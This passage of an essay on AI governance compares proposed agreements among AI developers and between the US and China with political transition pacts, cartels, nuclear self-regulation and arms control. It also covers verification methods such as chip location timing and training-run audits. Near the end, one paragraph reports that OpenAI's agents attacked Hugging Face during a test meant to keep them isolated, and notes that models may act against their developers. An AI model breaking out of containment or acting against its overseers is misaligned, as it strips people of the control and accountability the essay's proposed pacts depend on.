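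Local government is another weak point. After China began a national campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in provinces such as Hebei under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. An AI company that brings a province jobs and prestige could expect similar protection.

A treaty could rely instead on technical competence, central inspection teams and foreign inspectors. China's civil nuclear industry is an encouraging precedent, because its Party-led agencies work with the International Atomic Energy Agency. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which facilities to offer for inspection. An AI treaty that let it choose which data centres to show would be of little use.

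MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem, since the United States and China would check each other and neither would have to trust the other's regulator. It would still depend on officials in both countries to find undeclared chips. American agencies face political pressure too, though courts and journalists have more freedom to expose it.

### What one government can check about another

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to see. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 16 of these chips uses about as much power as 20 homes and could fit in an ordinary office.

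| What a government wants to check | Main methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | They don't show what the chips are computing |
| Location of chips | Sales records, inspections, signals from the chips | Some chips are old, smuggled or made in secret |
| Declared training runs | Monitoring devices, repeating parts of the run | Checks may expose trade secrets |
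| Small covert sites | Intelligence, whistleblowers | They need few chips and little power |
| Better algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers | A new idea can fit in someone's head |

Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server can help to verify where the chip is. The server sends a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the answer comes back within that time, the chip is at most 100 kilometres from the server. Delaying the answer can only make the chip look farther away, so a cheat who wanted it to look closer would have to extract the key. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can help customers locate their chips in a similar way. China would be unlikely to trust Nvidia's servers, and the United States couldn't assume that Chinese-made chips had the feature,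 so both governments would need to agree on the design.

Checking a declared training run is harder, but researchers have suggested a way. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors repeat the computation for a few intervals chosen at random. If the result doesn't match the next saved copy, the developer has to explain the difference. If a tenth of the intervals are false, checking 20 intervals at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one false one. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors could use a sealed computer that reports only whether the copies match.

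In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify how countries use large numbers of AI chips. These methods included security features inside the chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If one failed, the others might still catch a violation. But many of the devices did not exist yet or had not faced a serious attempt to defeat them, so a treaty signed now would have to rely on human inspectors at first.

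Small sites could undermine a computing limit. Sixteen H100s running at about half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic would reach MIRI's lower threshold in a week and its upper one in two years. A government with a hundred such sites could in theory reach the upper threshold in a week. In practice, slow connections between the sites would delay it, but better methods of distributed training keep reducing that delay.

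Progress in algorithms makes this worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, in a little over four years a developer could match the capability of today's 10^24-operation model with fewer than 10^22 operations, which would require no permission. A sudden advance could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

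Governments could start by limiting only what they can monitor from outside each other's territory, as they did with nuclear tests, beginning with the largest data centres. Such an agreement would not cover small sites or algorithms, just as the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, but it might give governments time to develop better inspections.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to start broader talks, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those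 risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors should be kept from using it.

Burnham has said elected governments must shape AI's future, and has pressed Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on what they are seeing in their research. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Until then, the Compact is a set of aims with no numerical limits, inspections or penalties.

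Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. But the G20 works by consensus, so either superpower can block a text. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, that Washington would press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Britain might avoid the need for a new body by asking existing national institutes to do the checking, but they would have only the powers their own governments gave them.

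Burnham also wants international agreement before Britain passes its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). This avoids putting companies in Britain under stricter rules than their rivals. It also means Britain is asking other countries to accept safeguards it has not yet made compulsory at home.

### What the United States and China have agreed

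The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

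US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A longer version of the story on ChinaTechNews.com adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

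The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An outsider would also find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

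The two leaders remain far apart on civilian AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day they met. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China may well be sincere, but rules that slowed the leading country would also help the one behind, so China's support for them is weak evidence of what it would give up.

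Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are ordering few of the chips they can still buy, because they are trying to make their own. If they succeed, the United States will have less to offer China in return for restraint, and its sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips.

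In July the United States and China also joined the other members of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, in issuing a *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). It encourages members to exchange good practice on secure and responsible AI. Like the two countries' agreements with each other, it sets no limit on how powerful a model anyone may train.

### One large concession or ten small ones

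Rivals who don't trust each other can begin with steps too small to be dangerous. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a country announce a modest concession, carry it out, and go further only if its rival responded. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, and the test-ban treaty followed within two months. The Cuban missile crisis had already frightened the American and Soviet governments, so Kennedy's promise may not have been the only cause.

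Suppose two states each agree to restrictions that leave them 60 units worse off and the other side 100 units better off. If both comply, each gains 40. They could do this in a single exchange or in ten equal steps, with each state checking that the other has complied with one step before taking the next.

| | One exchange | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each state per step | 60 | 6 |
| Benefit from the other's step | 100 | 10 |
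| Total gain if both always comply | 40 | 40 |
| Most a state can lose if the other cheats | 60 | 6 |
| What a cheat gains in total by cheating at the start | 100 | 10 |

In the single exchange, a state that cheats gets 100 instead of 40. If the exchange is split into ten steps, a state that cheats on the first gets 10 and loses the chance of 40. The victim loses only 6, and after two successful steps it would still be ahead if the other side cheated on the third.

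The tenth step has the same weakness as the last turn in Colombia's alternating presidency, because a state that cheats then saves 6 and has no later steps to lose. As in Colombia, a continuing relationship can keep the agreement from unravelling. Future trade or continued restraint would be enough if it were worth more than 6 to each state. With a single exchange, those future benefits would have to be worth more than 60.

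Staging therefore fails when the last step matters far more than the others. If nine steps each put 1 at stake and the tenth puts 51 at stake, the total is still 60, but a state can lose 51 at the end. The first nine steps also reveal little, because even a state that planned to cheat would take them. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods are useful, but they require so little that they don't show whether China or the United States would ever stop a major training run. A shift in power can also make the last step decisive, if a state that cheats then gains a lead its rival can never close.

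Slow detection weakens staging too. If a state needs three steps to discover cheating, it can lose 18 instead of 6. A treaty should therefore leave enough time between steps for inspectors to finish their work.

Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The limit on training, the hardest part, could also be phased in. Governments could start with a ceiling of 10^27 operations and halve it every three months, so that neither side would have to make its biggest sacrifice all at once. Ten halvings would bring the ceiling down to about 10^24, MIRI's limit, but this would take two and a half years, and the early ceilings might hardly slow anyone down. Monthly halvings would take less than a year, but they would be safe only if inspectors could detect a violation within a month, which nobody has yet shown they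 can do.

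## How far the comparison can be trusted

Nobody has yet signed an AI pact with costly limits, so the case for borrowing from democratic transitions depends on an inference:

1. Certain features, such as guarantees, monitoring and an organisation able to punish a breach, caused some political pacts to hold.
2. AI developers and governments face the same kind of problem as the people who made those pacts.
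3. Those features can be built for AI.
4. Building them would therefore make AI agreements more likely to hold.

If a reader gives the three premises probabilities of 70%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is only 29%. The conclusion could still be right for other reasons, since inspections might help an AI agreement even if no dictatorship had ever negotiated its own end. But then the history of Spain or Poland would not be evidence for the conclusion.

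### Where the inference could fail

Iakovlev concedes that strong organisations may explain both why rivals made a pact and why it lasted. The terms may also result from trust rather than create it, since negotiators probably offer generous guarantees when they already expect to keep them. Colombia's parties may have split the government equally because neither still hoped to destroy the other. If so, AI developers who copied the terms would not gain the trust that produced them.

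The best reply is that some breaches happened just when the theory predicts. Sudan's generals, for example, seized power weeks before they were due to hand over the chair of the Sovereignty Council. The reply is stronger for features that also seem to work in other fields, where the evidence has different biases. This is more true of monitoring and outside enforcement than of mediation by a church.

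The claim that AI developers face the same kind of problem as South Africa's negotiators is open to challenge because commitment problems are very common. Fishing villages and couples who share the housework have them too, so having one in common doesn't make developers and negotiators much alike.

Scholars have had a similar argument about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics say the two technologies are too different because AI is general-purpose, harder to detect and developed mostly by private companies. Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy don't need a close match. It provides a vocabulary for describing rivalry and cautionary examples of approaches that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a successful nuclear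 policy would not work for AI is also useful.

The useful vocabulary that transitions provide is a good reason to study them, but it can't support the conclusion, which is a prediction about what would make agreements last.

A practical objection to the third premise, that the features can be built, is that negotiators in Tunisia and Poland already had strong unions in place. Tunisia's trade union federation was 67 years old when it mediated in 2013. The evaluators who might play a similar role in AI are small and new, and they work inside companies with the companies' permission.

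Some institutions have gained authority while they were young. South Africa's Constitutional Court was less than three years old when it rejected the draft constitution. But the two sides had agreed in advance to obey its judges, and AI developers have not yet made such an agreement.

### Six differences between the cases

Governments can fine AI companies, search their offices and order them to stop. Negotiators in a dictatorship had no such enforcer, so a pact among AI companies has an advantage. The advantage is smaller if the government wants its own companies to win the AI race, and it disappears in agreements between governments. Reluctant companies can also lobby the government for a weak law instead of bargaining with their rivals.

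AI executives also have less to fear personally than rulers did. In December 1989 Romanian soldiers shot the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and his wife after a trial of about an hour. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered him a job within three days. An executive mostly stands to lose money and status, which a side payment can cover, but no payment makes up for a life sentence. However, many rulers negotiated partly because they feared something worse. AI executives should therefore be easier to satisfy than generals but harder to persuade that they need a deal, though those who think AI might kill everyone, including them, are an exception.

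The speed of AI development makes a pact harder to sustain. Most political guarantees protect things that keep their value for years, such as a general's freedom or a party's seats. But an AI developer that cheats for a few months might win the race for good, and in the incentive model this possibility can break a pact even when the developers are patient.

Secret violations can also undermine a pact. Democratic transitions provide little evidence about them, because a broken amnesty or a cancelled election is public. Cartels and arms control agreements are better comparisons because their members can cheat in secret.

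Much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the agreement. Signatories have reason to complain about a breach that harms them. But if two developers both quietly relax the same safety test, each saves money, the public bears the extra risk, and neither has a reason to report the other. This makes a pact easier to maintain formally but less likely to protect anyone. Political pacts have the same flaw, as the families of Uruguay's disappeared discovered. An AI pact would need to give someone outside the industry the right to bring a complaint.

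Finally, AI models may act against their developers' wishes. Political leaders sometimes had a similar problem with their soldiers. In February 1981 Spanish officers stormed parliament and held its members hostage overnight, although the army's commander-in-chief, King Juan Carlos, supported democracy. The coup failed after he ordered the army to stay loyal. A developer may not be able to regain control of its models by giving an order. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated.

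A developer's promise is worth less if the developer can't control what its models do. Rivals might be unable to tell an accident from cheating, and a developer that cheated could blame its model. A pact would therefore have to hold each developer responsible for what its models do, whether or not the developer intended it. The shared danger from these models also gives developers a reason for restraint, but they disagree about how large it is, so this difference from pacts between political elites probably hurts an agreement more than it helps.

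### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

Industry self-regulation looks more like the Accord than any transition does. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but set no amount, and each company assessed its own progress.

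King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that joined were dirtier than comparable companies that didn't, and then improved more slowly. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to them, while members improved no faster than before.

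The evidence that members did worse is inconclusive. When King and Lenox used a method that relied on companies joining or leaving during the period, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. But none of the tests showed that the programme made its members cleaner.

By the time of the study, the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox also point out that the companies were protecting a shared reputation. Fishermen who want to protect their catch have to stop overfishing, but an association that wants to protect its reputation can try to change public opinion instead. The Accord has a similar weakness, since it doesn't say how safe a model must be.

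The nuclear industry did better. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO worked. Teams of about 20 inspectors, some borrowed from other operators, visited each site every two years. INPO graded the sites from 1 to 5, and its president read out every grade to the operators' chief executives in a private room. Any executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Poor grades also led to higher insurance premiums, and an operator that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance.

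Peer pressure wasn't always enough. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they had found workers asleep on the job. The operator failed to respond adequately for more than two years, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the recovery plan, and several senior executives lost their jobs.

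Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation have fallen a good deal since the 1980s. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every operator belonged to it and the government tightened its own rules after the accident. Still, the contrast with Responsible Care supports Andrew King's later conclusion, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes have some outside threat behind them, use impartial checks and can change their rules.

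This agrees with the evidence from transitions, where unions mattered because they could strike. But INPO also suggests an industry can build an effective enforcer from nothing if a regulator backs it. INPO's members had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, since they believed one more accident could ruin them all. They also had little to lose by sharing what they knew, because most served separate territories.

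AI developers compete directly, which makes it harder for them to adopt a model like INPO, the nuclear industry's safety institute. The oil spill commission saw a similar difficulty for oil companies, which use varied, fast-changing technology and want to hide it from competitors. It recommended a safety institute for them, but not an exact copy of INPO. INPO also took nine years to establish its authority, until 1988, the year of the Peach Bottom dismissals. At its recent pace, METR's measure of AI capability would double 30 times in the same period.

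Even the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) struggles with newcomers. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others thought it was too early to commit to rules written for large conventional plants. Meanwhile, the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. If INPO works partly because of government oversight, its success could weaken that oversight.

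### Cartels

Cartel members are closer to AI developers than generals are in that they agree in secret to restrain themselves, can't enforce the agreement in court and can profit by breaking it. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) found that cartels last about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, while others survive for decades.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a later study by Levenstein and Suslow (2010), covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average. The average for all cartels is probably lower, because prosecutors seldom pursue one that collapses within months. Nobody knows how long the cartels that escaped detection lasted.

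A third of the 81 cartels had a scheme to compensate members whose sales differed from what the cartel had planned. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from a company that had sold less the following year. Cartels with such schemes were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse.

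This finding seems to contradict the incentive model, in which the threat of retaliation deters developers from cheating, but a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so the cartels that retaliated may already have been in trouble. The finding is more useful as a warning against relying on all-out retaliation. An AI pact could instead require a developer that exceeded its computing allowance to give up the same amount in the next quarter. That would work for small overruns, but not if the extra computing had produced a breakthrough, because the developer couldn't give that up as a producer could give up surplus citric acid.

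Cartels also found ways to check on each other without revealing everything. Several in Europe sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss company, which combined them and returned only the totals. An evaluator could do something similar for AI developers, although totals would not show which developers had cheated.

In the case studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed in 2006, new competitors caused just over a third of cartel breakdowns, and disputes over how to share the gains caused about a quarter. Cheating caused less than 10%. Other research attributes far more failures to cheating and internal disputes, up to 59% in one sample, partly because it counts the two together. In the market for vitamin B6, Chinese producers raised their share from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned it the following year. An AI pact that left out Chinese developers might fail for the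 same reason.

The research on cartels and the history of transitions therefore support the same conclusions about side payments, monitoring and the danger of leaving strong rivals outside an agreement. The cartel research gives more reason to hope that rivals can recover from a failed agreement. Swedish brewers spent about a decade on largely unsuccessful negotiations before forming a cartel in 1894, and their next one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. Developers whose first pact collapsed might also learn enough to make a better one, unless the collapse had already let one of them win.

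The comparison with cartels is too optimistic in one important way, because cartel members earn more as soon as everyone complies, whereas AI developers would usually have to give up revenue in return for safety. But cartels were also illegal, and antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels, though often only after a member had confessed. A lawful AI pact could have government support.

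Impatience is another concern. The 2010 study found that cartels were less stable when a member was close to bankruptcy, but that market interest rates made no clear difference. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) found, in more than 500 American cases, that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, presumably because companies then cared less about future profits. The findings on interest rates differ, but both studies suggest that an AI developer desperate for its next round of funding would be a risky partner.

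### Arms control

Governments have negotiated over dangerous technology for decades and have usually failed to agree. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle. Inspectors have to see enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to attack it. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states won't agree, even when a deal would make both better off.

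Democratic transitions mostly suggest that more openness is better, but arms control suggests that openness can also be dangerous. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that AI companies share this worry.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* explains that how hard a technology is to control depends on how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and how closely the technology is tied into the rest of the economy. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use. According to War on the Rocks, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold valuable commercial secrets. These difficulties help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system, although politics also played a part.

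AI falls between these examples, since a large data centre is easy to find but what it is used for is hard to tell. Arms control therefore gives more reason for pessimism than the 64% success rate of political pacts, and it is probably the better guide for agreements between governments.

Researchers in both fields agree that rivals are more willing to accept limits when neither can expect to win. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s because it would have preserved America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could devastate the other.

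But waiting carries a risk that it seldom carried in transitions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements against secrecy, states may never be able to trust that their rivals have no hidden projects. If governments began tracking all AI chips now, a secret data centre would be much less likely later. So even if serious limits have to wait for a stalemate, monitoring should start before then.

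Signed treaties have often lasted a long time, but they haven't always survived a decline in relations. Inspectors could check whether a government was complying, but they couldn't keep it willing to comply. The 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles was in force for 31 years before the United States withdrew in 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists it with two other abandoned treaties, and notes that in 2023 Russia suspended the transparency measures of New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

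Vaynman draws a more hopeful link between transitions and arms control in a 2026 book, arguing that political upheaval inside a country can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may want a written agreement with light monitoring, in case the next leaders behave differently. States that had expected their rival to cheat may risk an agreement with its new government, but only with intensive inspections. The 1987 missile treaty, which the Soviet Union signed less than three years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, seems to fit the second pattern. A change of government, or of chief executive at an AI developer, might create a similar opening for an agreement on AI.

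### Whether anyone has applied pacts to AI before

A search of preprints posted since the start of 2025 found no study that applies transition pacts directly to AI developers. The search was narrow and did not cover books, journals or older work, so such a study may well exist.

Other comparisons are easy to find. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI companies from aviation and nuclear power. RAND has studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries. *Advanced AI governance*, a broad review of the field, has a category for historical case studies, but its summary describes them as studies of how societies developed and governed technologies. That gives researchers looking there for precedents little reason to consider political pacts such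 as Spain's in 1977.

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), existing research on such agreements assumes either that states would punish violations with ordinary sanctions or that each would hold a key that could shut down the others' AI systems. This leaves out a third option, guarantees like those that generals and opposition leaders exchanged. The paper also argues that reputation would probably not be enough, because reputation matters most when states still gain from trading with each other, and states with advanced AI may no longer need to trade with the rest.

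The lack of direct work is a reason for less confidence in the comparison, though it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong. Critics have had years to find faults in the nuclear analogy. But as far as the search shows, no specialist in transitions has publicly checked whether an embedded evaluator is anything like a trade union, or whether a computing allowance could do the job of a reserved seat in parliament. Mistakes in matching such things are easy to make and hard for an outsider to notice.

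The comparison can at least be tested. If the history of pacts is a good guide, promises without guarantees or penalties should produce documents and committees but few real sacrifices. The Accord is such a promise. If its six signatories accepted serious limits on their own development in 2027 while its terms stayed this weak, that would be good evidence that AI companies don't behave like the rivals in these transitions.
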